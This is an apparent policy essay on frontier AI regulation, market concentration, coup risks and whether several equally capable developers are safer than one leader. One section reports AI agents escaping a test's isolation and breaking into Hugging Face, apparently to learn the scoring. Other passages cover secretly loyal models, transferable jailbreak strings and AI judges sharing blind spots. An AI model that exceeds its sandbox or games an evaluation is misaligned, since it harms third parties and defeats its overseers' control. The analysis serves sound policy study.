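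The remaining reason is that a single firm might gain overwhelming power, which is the concern the no-winner argument attacks. Some supporters of regulation surely have this in mind. But if preventing it were the main purpose, the laws would be an odd way to do so, because a company can publish its safety plan, report every incident on time and still gain that power. A legislature that feared one winner would presumably limit mergers, computing power or exclusive contracts.

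### Regulating the company

In January 2025, Dean Ball wrote that AI discoveries could not be monopolized. That July, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argued for rules that apply only to the largest developers. They focus on what should make a company subject to such rules, and they reject the two usual answers.

One objection to regulating uses of AI, instead of a few developers, is that it burdens far more people. Under one Texas bill, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Another objection is that users can't do much about a danger that arose in training, such as a model that deceives them.

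The other is to regulate models, usually those above a compute threshold. One of their objections to this is that many risks don't come from a model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release. A risk can also come from a combination of models, such as a skilled general agent working with a weaker model that knows about dangerous pathogens.

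One alternative is to cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to do so this year. Its proponents compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve each drug individually because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to trick it.

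This approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly retrain, combine and extend existing ones. A law could require the company to disclose at regular intervals what dangerous capabilities it has found in anything it is training or running, instead of requiring a report for each new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious.

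They accept the more serious objection, that the rule would miss dangerous models from companies that spend less. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would not be enough, but it would still be necessary because the newest models would bring dangers of their own.

Spending is also an imperfect sign of danger. Meta almost certainly spends enough to qualify, although its best public model was far behind the leader in November 2026. A company that spends $900 million on a better model would be exempt. The amount a company "plans" to spend is also easy to dispute. These flaws seem tolerable in a law that requires disclosure, but they would matter more in one that could block a release.

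### Five equal developers

To see how much the case for these rules depends on the fear of one winner, suppose five companies have equally capable models, the same computing power and equally good staff, and everyone knows none will ever pull ahead. Suppose also that each model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen if its safeguards failed.

A novice who wants to use AI to make people ill needs only one capable model, so the danger is no smaller when five companies have equally good ones. The people who would fall ill are still third parties. Five companies are still few enough to find and rich enough to comply, and if the same rule applies to all of them, none loses ground to the others.

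Convergence slightly weakens the case for disclosure. A regulator that has tested one model can make a good guess about what the other four can do. But it learns much less about their safeguards, since equally capable models can differ a lot in how readily they help an attacker. It also learns little about how each company protects its model weights or uses its models internally. The fifth report may be less useful than the first, but it is probably still useful enough to require.

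Convergence removes only the fear of a single dominant developer. The five developers together might still hold a great deal of power, but that is a reason for anti-concentration rules, and most frontier-targeted rules would not reduce that power.

Aviation is a roughly similar case. Boeing and Airbus have sold comparable airliners for decades, and neither can dominate the other, but regulators still certify each new design from both companies. Nobody proposed ending certification because the manufacturers were evenly matched. The existence of a similar Airbus plane did not protect the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

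The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation authorities test against detailed standards developed over decades of investigating crashes, and nothing similar exists for AI. SB 53 does not certify anything. Aviation law also covers small manufacturers, with lighter rules for small aircraft. The comparison therefore supports regulating each developer whether or not its competitors' models are equally capable, but it does not support exempting a small developer whose model is just as dangerous.

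### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR investigated and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI at the time, so the harm did not depend on OpenAI having a decisive lead. It also did not depend on a malicious user or a public release. The victim was another company, and closer competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have protected it.

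The break-in fell far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, so it is evidence of how such harm can happen but not of how bad it could get. It also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about companies, because the way OpenAI had isolated the test mattered as well as the agents' abilities. A rule about the properties of models would not cover how a company isolates its tests.

Existing rules might not have helped much either. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the state laws as generally requiring actual harm, such as injury or property loss, before an event counts as a critical safety incident, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a similar break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. It would also require large developers to summarize the risks of using their models internally every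 three months.

### More models above fixed thresholds

Parity is a problem for rules with a fixed compute threshold, because as more developers train at the scale of the leaders, a rule that legislators wrote for a handful of models can end up covering dozens.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly this would happen. They start from the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

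The answer depends on how evenly developers share the computing power. At most two developers can train at the scale of the year's largest model if that model takes half of all the computing power used for training, but up to 20 can if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, so they gave more weight to the smaller shares. The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

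| Models | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. Epoch counts a base model and the versions its developer makes by further training as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that counted such versions separately would cover more models.

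The first part of Kumar and Manning's forecast fits the evidence well. They estimate that 23 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. A later Epoch list, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, has 33, almost exactly halfway between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025.

Later counts are hard to use. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. Three is well below the median forecast of seven for the end of 2025. The combined total of about 18 is also smaller than the 33 on Epoch's earlier list, and the three models include none of the leading models of 2026. The most likely explanation is that developers stopped publishing the information needed for an estimate.

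Even the earlier list is largely guesswork. Epoch labels only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it names another 22 models that might be above the list's cutoff. For several models, it estimated the computation from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, but the count CSIS reports is above it.

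CSIS concludes from its count that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That doesn't follow, because the law depends on how much computation a developer actually used, which the developer knows even if outsiders don't. This confusion is a good reason to require developers to report their computation, since a government otherwise can't tell how many models its law covers.

The effect of a low threshold has already become a political issue in Europe. France and Germany pushed to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who supports strong safety rules, also favoured revising it. By April 2026, observers expected tens more models to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change,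 according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Revenue and spending conditions limit the problem in America. Eighty models trained with more than 10^26 operations might come from only ten companies, and a company that already has a safety plan can extend it to another model with fairly little extra work. The number of developers therefore matters more than the number of models, at least for duties that a company fulfils once.

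### Why compute predicts danger less well

A threshold can also cover too few models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is attractive because developers can measure it and even estimate it before training starts. But if developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

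At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that took 10^26 training operations at the start of 2026 would take 10^25 by about April 2028. A new model with that capability would then fall below SB 53's compute threshold, however rich its developer was.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training. OpenAI's o1 did better the longer it worked on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that DeepSeek-V3.2 later outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working out its answers. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which the rules would cover. They think rules about models remain useful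 but want governments to add rules about companies, cloud providers and the systems people build around models.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers use one model to write training data for another, restart failed runs from a saved copy, and try methods that turn out not to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these uses of compute should count, and point out that different states could give different answers. The FRONTIER Act bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of further training an existing model.

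A developer that is exempt, or has only light duties, may match the capabilities of one that the rules cover fully. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill targeted. Under SB 53, a developer with a model above the threshold and revenue of $400 million has to report incidents but need not publish a safety plan. The "large" tier in the FRONTIER Act bill requires both revenue and spending, so a lab that spent $5 billion on a model, kept it for its own use and earned nothing would not qualify.

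### Other ways to draw the line

One reply is to set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model so far. Such a rule would cover either all or none of the developers that train at the same scale, so parity is no problem for it. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. A regulator could set the threshold every three months so that developers know whether the rule applies to them.

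A relative threshold rises as the largest models grow, but a model doesn't become less dangerous when larger ones appear. Epoch AI projects that the computation used to train the largest model will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate the threshold would rise tenfold in about 18 months, and a new model as large as today's largest would then be exempt. If today's largest model could help someone make a weapon, so could the exempt one. A relative threshold makes sense for unfamiliar dangers, which are likely to appear at the frontier first, but much less sense for a known danger that requires only a fixed level of skill.

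For known dangers, a capability threshold fits better. An early version of SB 1047 would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced this test with a training cost above $100 million, so the bill no longer covered capable models that were cheap to train. The European law uses both approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate smaller models. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

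But capability is hard to measure, and developers and regulators would argue about the tests. DeepSeek's and CAISI's tests of V4 Pro gave very different estimates of how far it trailed the frontier. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have an incentive to make its model look weak or not to look for dangerous capabilities. Some of these capabilities become apparent only during or after training, which is late for a rule about how to train safely. If a regulator ran its own tests and decided which developers to regulate, that would reduce the disputes and the evasion, but some capabilities would still be discovered late.

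A threshold based on the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, avoids most of the measurement problems and needs little revision when training methods change. It covers all the leading developers, however close their capabilities are. It can miss a developer that follows the leaders while spending much less, which a capability rule could catch. The two therefore work better together, with company-wide duties for the biggest spenders and a power for regulators to designate particular models from anyone else.

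The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them would handle the growing number of models above 10^26 operations. If methods that need less compute made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Even a good definition doesn't solve the problem of dangerous models that many developers can afford to make. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. They doubt that strict limits on owning or using such models would work for long without close cooperation between countries, and they worry about the cost to personal liberty. They most confidently support heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who had built the model.

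## Concentration of capability, computing power, markets and political power

"Concentration" can mean at least four things: how far the best model is ahead of the rest, who controls the computers that models need, how customers divide their spending, or how few people must cooperate to take control of a government or an army. According to the no-winner argument, close scores are a sign that power is dispersed, but scores measure only the first kind of concentration. In 2026, the leading models were close in capability, while five companies owned most of the world's AI computing power and three developers received most of what businesses spent on models.

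### Similar scores and unequal computing power

By mid-November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 4 points of each other on the Intelligence Index. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds a similar pattern when it accounts for price. The number of developers offering the cheapest model at some level of quality rose from 2 to 8 in three years.

Ownership of computing power moved the other way. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all that suppliers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

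OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. The table below combines estimates of computing power from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the Arena ratings for March 2026. The unit of computing power is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | 90% range | Arena rating, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
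| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1,481 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1,494 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1,503 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1,335 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1,495 |

SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's computing power and a slightly higher rating. Computing power here includes the chips that serve customers, which made up roughly half of OpenAI's total in 2025. A developer with more chips may therefore have more users, or run more experiments, without having a better model on the market.

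Newcomers can still rent a lot of computing power because the top developers do not yet use most of it. Epoch AI expects they may take a much larger share within a few years.

### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. No firm leads that market, but US antitrust agencies classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines. Three equal firms would score 3,333.

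Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,770, and the remaining 12% can add at most 144, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration was between 2,770 and 2,914. The shares come from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, but they would have to be badly wrong for the index to fall below 1,800.

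The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, depends on which companies count as separate. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of the market for generative AI, Microsoft had 30% and Google had 7%. Counted separately, these three firms contribute 39² + 30² + 7², or 2,470, to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Counting the two as one firm raises the figure to 69² + 7², or 4,810.

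Leading developers can lose their position even in a highly concentrated market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten leading models at the end of the study had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. This is good evidence of competition, although OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than most.

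The same study shows why models of similar quality may not sell equally well. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with equal benchmark scores, yet they never reached 30% of usage. Most firms that used several models still relied on one for more than 90% of their usage.

### Why the number of developers may shrink

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek first warned of concentration in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, when they revised the paper, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek described the competition as fierce but kept the warning, because most of their reasons do not depend on one developer being ahead.

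One argument for expecting concentration is that training a model is very expensive but serving another customer is cheap, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost more thinly. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and edit text, which favours large general-purpose developers over specialists. Spending on computation for frontier models roughly tripled every year.

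If the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than developers' earnings, the market can support fewer developers. Suppose, hypothetically, that developers together earn $60 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support six of them. If earnings double every year and the required spending triples, it can support four a year later and only two the year after that. The two remaining developers could have equally good models. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. If profits do, the number of developers could rise.

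They compare AI with search engines and social media, where years of costly competition ended with one or a few dominant companies. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT, unlike a social network, is useful even if nobody else joins, and each user gains little when others do. Habit and user data favour the leaders in both cases, though user data are not the main source of better models. Only one of their mechanisms, in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one faster, works by widening a leader's advantage.

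xAI is the best counterexample. It had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, so the market was open to newcomers at the time, at least to one with Elon Musk's money.

### Dependence on cloud and chip companies

Competition authorities have looked closely at the companies that supply AI developers. According to figures the OECD cites, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. That share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had 74% of their market.

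Some of these suppliers are also investors and competitors. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three deals involved more than $20 billion, and all three cloud companies also develop their own models. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, warned in the FTC announcement that such deals can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Shishene Jing argues in ProMarket that a market can look competitive while investments between the largest companies weaken their reasons to compete.

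British and European regulators have examined cloud services more generally. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recommended considering special rules for Microsoft and Amazon. The two together received up to 70% of British customers' cloud spending, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue those cases for now, according to *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the law firm Macfarlanes. Three months later the European Commission provisionally concluded that both companies' cloud services should count as "gatekeepers", a status that carries extra duties under EU competition rules.

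This is evidence of dependence, but only weak evidence of harm to AI developers, since most cloud customers do not train frontier models. Developers can depend on cloud companies even when no developer is ahead. If three equally good developers rent from the same few cloud companies, those companies are in a strong position, perhaps stronger than if a single developer had a model that every cloud company wanted to offer.

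Parity helps more when a developer refuses to serve a competitor. Anthropic cut off a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later cut off OpenAI and xAI. Brookings points out that a customer in this position can switch to a similar model. If all three leading developers refused, parity would protect the customer less, and the main alternative would be cheap open-weight models from China. All three developers' terms of service restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

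### Sacks on corporate and state power

Sacks valued having several strong companies mainly because he thought they would make it harder for corporate and state power to combine. He does not explain how in his post, as Marginal Revolution reprinted it. Perhaps he meant that a government that wanted chatbots to suppress an opinion would have to persuade or threaten every major developer, and any developer that refused could attract the others' dissatisfied users.

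This is plausible for censorship of public chatbots, but his own example, the Twitter Files, fits it badly. The files are internal documents about how Twitter moderated posts and dealt with government officials. Twitter had strong competitors at the time, including Facebook and YouTube, and officials were in contact with those companies too.

Events in 2026 also suggest that a government can control several rivals at once. Within five weeks that summer, the US government restricted or delayed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over fears of hacking, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. These measures were not censorship and may have been wise, but having a close competitor did not protect either company from them.

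A government that wants to buy AI for surveillance or war needs only one willing supplier. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense was considering replacing Anthropic, its preferred supplier, as Brookings noted. When several models are equally good, a government loses little by switching, so one company's refusal has less effect.

### AI-enabled coups

There is no standard measure of how concentrated control over armed force is. Political scientists count coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. But these counts cover only past events, so a better guide to the effect of AI is the number of people a leader needs in order to control armed force.

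Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automating the security forces would weaken this check, and that better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they had any effect.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could let a small group seize power. They think the danger is significantly higher with one leading developer, but still serious with several equally capable ones. Their argument is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and they do not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power.

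An army or a government could replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. This does not require any developer to be ahead, because a president could buy the systems from the third-best company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists people already in office among those who might seize power this way.

Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which would persist in successors the models helped to build and in models the army bought. Parity between developers helps because auditors with equally capable AI have a better chance of finding the loyalty, and an army that buys from several independent companies does not depend on one of them. These safeguards work only if the army does buy from several companies and auditors are allowed to inspect the models.

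The third danger is exclusive access to the most powerful systems. One developer could gain it by developing far more capable systems than its rivals. Even if several companies were equally capable, a few executives at one of them could gain exclusive access to its best systems by restricting their employees' access and replacing researchers with AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system.

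The gap between developers and everyone else matters as much here as the gaps among developers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, the first four months will bring as much progress as three years at the recent rate. If three developers went through this at the same time and each released its models with a four-month delay, they would stay level with each other, but the public would be three years of progress behind them.

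*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering it. Suppose three companies supply an army's drones, and the government could regain control of the army through any one of them. If all three run their software on the same cloud, the cloud's owner can block all three routes. Three equally capable rivals would then provide much less protection than they seem to.

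### Do frontier rules entrench the largest companies?

Critics argue that rules aimed at frontier developers increase concentration. In the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, and all three wanted outside testing before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee.

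Regulation can favour large companies partly because a fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. A cost of $5 million a year, for example, is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million, 1% at $500 million and 0.01% at $50 billion. Large companies also have the money and political access to help write the rules, and they may prefer duties that they already fulfil. The OECD warns that lobbying by dominant firms can distort competition in this way.

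Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence from outside frontier AI that a rule with good aims can favour large firms, at least for a time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising.

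But the privacy law applied to small firms too, whereas most duties under SB 53 begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. An exempt start-up pays nothing for those duties, so if anything the law gives it a small advantage over the leaders. A company just above the threshold can easily afford a safety plan. Such laws also probably didn't cause the present concentration, since three developers already had 88% of business spending before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

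A revenue threshold only partly answers the charge that regulation favors the largest companies. A threshold of $50 million, the figure in the draft Great American AI Act, protects fewer firms than one of $500 million. Neither changes who writes the standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, but that funding would give the largest companies an obvious way to influence it. A body with public funding and its own technical staff would be less exposed to their influence.

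Restrictions on release can also concentrate access. The OECD warns that large incumbents in fields such as cybersecurity and finance may benefit when only selected organizations can use the strongest models. Exempting small developers does not help small customers who are not selected. It also does not address the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, who want developers to share powerful systems with several independent institutions.

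The argument that regulation entrenches the leading developers is strongest against licensing, because a regulator can block a new company's model. It is weak against disclosure rules that apply only above a high revenue threshold. Neither Axios nor The Next Web reports any measurements of rules on frontier AI driving out competitors, and most of those rules are too recent to study well.

### What follows for each kind of rule

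Capability parity is a good reason to hesitate before breaking up a model developer, because customers have alternatives and leaders often lose their place. It does little to justify ignoring a cloud company's investments in the developers it supplies, or approving a merger between two of three equal firms, which would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration from 3,333 to 5,556.

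The case for rules aimed at frontier developers mostly holds when those developers have similar capabilities, and the risk of a coup strengthens it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to check their models for secret loyalties, disclose how they use their computing power, and have security that even senior executives can't bypass. These duties would fall on only a few developers, and they make sense when several have similar capabilities. The objection that such rules entrench the largest companies is a reason to keep the thresholds high and compliance costs low, and to stop those companies from writing the standards.

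The two kinds of rule can also conflict. Korinek and Vipra suggest that making leading developers share research results, or encouraging open models, would help competitors keep up, but that this may be unacceptable if the models are dangerous. Combining the leading developers into one national project might make their models harder to steal, but it would also remove the rivals that could check the project's work.

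## Whether several equal developers are safer than one leader

The best reason to think parity makes AI safer is that equal rivals can check one another. Sacks valued competition partly for this reason. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman likewise write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If parity were enough protection, frontier-targeted rules would add little. Parity does protect against some dangers, above all the abuse of power by a single winner, but it also gives each developer a reason to hurry and increases the number of developers where something can go wrong.

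### The case for a balance of power

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and one model escapes its developer's control or its owner uses it to attack others. The other four developers can use their own models to help detect the attack, repair the damage and stop the next attempt. Even selfish rivals have reason to resist an attack on themselves. Customers of the failed model can switch to another within days, and the failure is recoverable because no single company's system runs everything. If one developer were far ahead, nobody outside it would have tools good enough to check its claims, and a serious mistake might have no remedy.

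Much of this argument is right, but it assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking and that there is time to respond. Both assumptions hold fairly well for hacking. A company can use the best available model to search its own software for flaws, and it can usually restore what an attacker destroys. Even so, an attacker needs only one important flaw that the company hasn't fixed.

Biology is a much worse case, because equal models don't give attackers and defenders equal chances. Even if one model can design a vaccine as fast as another can design a pathogen, someone still has to manufacture the vaccine and get it to billions of people, while the pathogen spreads by itself.

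Customers' freedom to switch developers does little to protect outsiders. If a model is cheap and useful, customers have little reason to leave it just because it might help a stranger make a weapon.

### How the risk grows with the number of developers

Let p be the chance that one developer causes a disaster over some period. If n developers each run this risk independently, the chance that all of them avoid a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes it is

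1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer carries an independent 5% risk, the combined risk is 23% with five developers and 40% with ten. To bring the combined risk of five developers back to 5%, each would have to cut its own risk to about 1%.

The formula assumes that developers fail independently and that p stays the same as n grows, but neither is quite true. Developers can learn from one another's accidents, which lowers p, and competition can raise it. Developers that build similar systems may also fail at the same time for the same reason.

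Suppose each developer's risk is still 5%, but 2 percentage points of it come from a flaw that all five models share.

| Assumption about five developers | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 23% | 1 in 3 million |
| 2% chance of a shared flaw, the rest independent | 16% | 1 in 50 |
| They always fail together | 5% | 1 in 20 |

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with an engineered pandemic, the middle column matters. Having more developers then raises the risk, though shared flaws make the increase slightly smaller. The balance-of-power argument relies on the last column, because it assumes some working systems will always be left to deal with a broken one. That protection is very strong if failures are independent, but even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of it.

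### Why similar models may share flaws

Shared designs and distillation help keep developers level, but they can also give their models the same flaws, as can training on much of the same public text. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that nearly all AI systems may therefore inherit the same problems from a few underlying models.

In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models and found that the models often made the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

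Some of this agreement is probably harmless. One wrong answer may be more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is mistaken, two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Exam questions also don't test whether models would disobey people in the same circumstances.

That year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied the use of one model to judge another, which is closer to the balance-of-power argument. They found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved. If a government relies on one company's AI to inspect another's, the inspection may miss important flaws that the two systems share.

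Attacks developed on one model can also work on others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made open-weight models ignore their safeguards, then tried the strings on closed models. They worked more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are old, but they were of the same generation, and the gap between them shows that models with similar capabilities don't necessarily share the same weaknesses.

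One advantage of shared flaws is that an accident at one company warns the others. In Choi and colleagues' model, if two firms' technologies are perfectly correlated, one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe too. The warning is useful mainly when the first accident is small rather than catastrophic.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman racing model

The analysis so far assumes that each developer's chance of failure is fixed. But how careful a developer is depends partly on its rivals. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

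Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

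A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

The result that bears most directly on parity comes from the case where all teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then a little under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore stays out of the way as long as

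s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes precautions only up to a safety level of Δ/e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the second team narrows the gap to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%, and if the two teams are exactly equal, they take no precautions.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Lowering safety also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

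The table applies the paper's formulas to three settings. In each cell, the first figure is the risk with two teams and the second is the risk with five.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| Half the hostility (µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 4, e = 1) | 0%, 20% | 8%, 33% | 23%, 45% |

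Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but there are exceptions outside it. For example, when µ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

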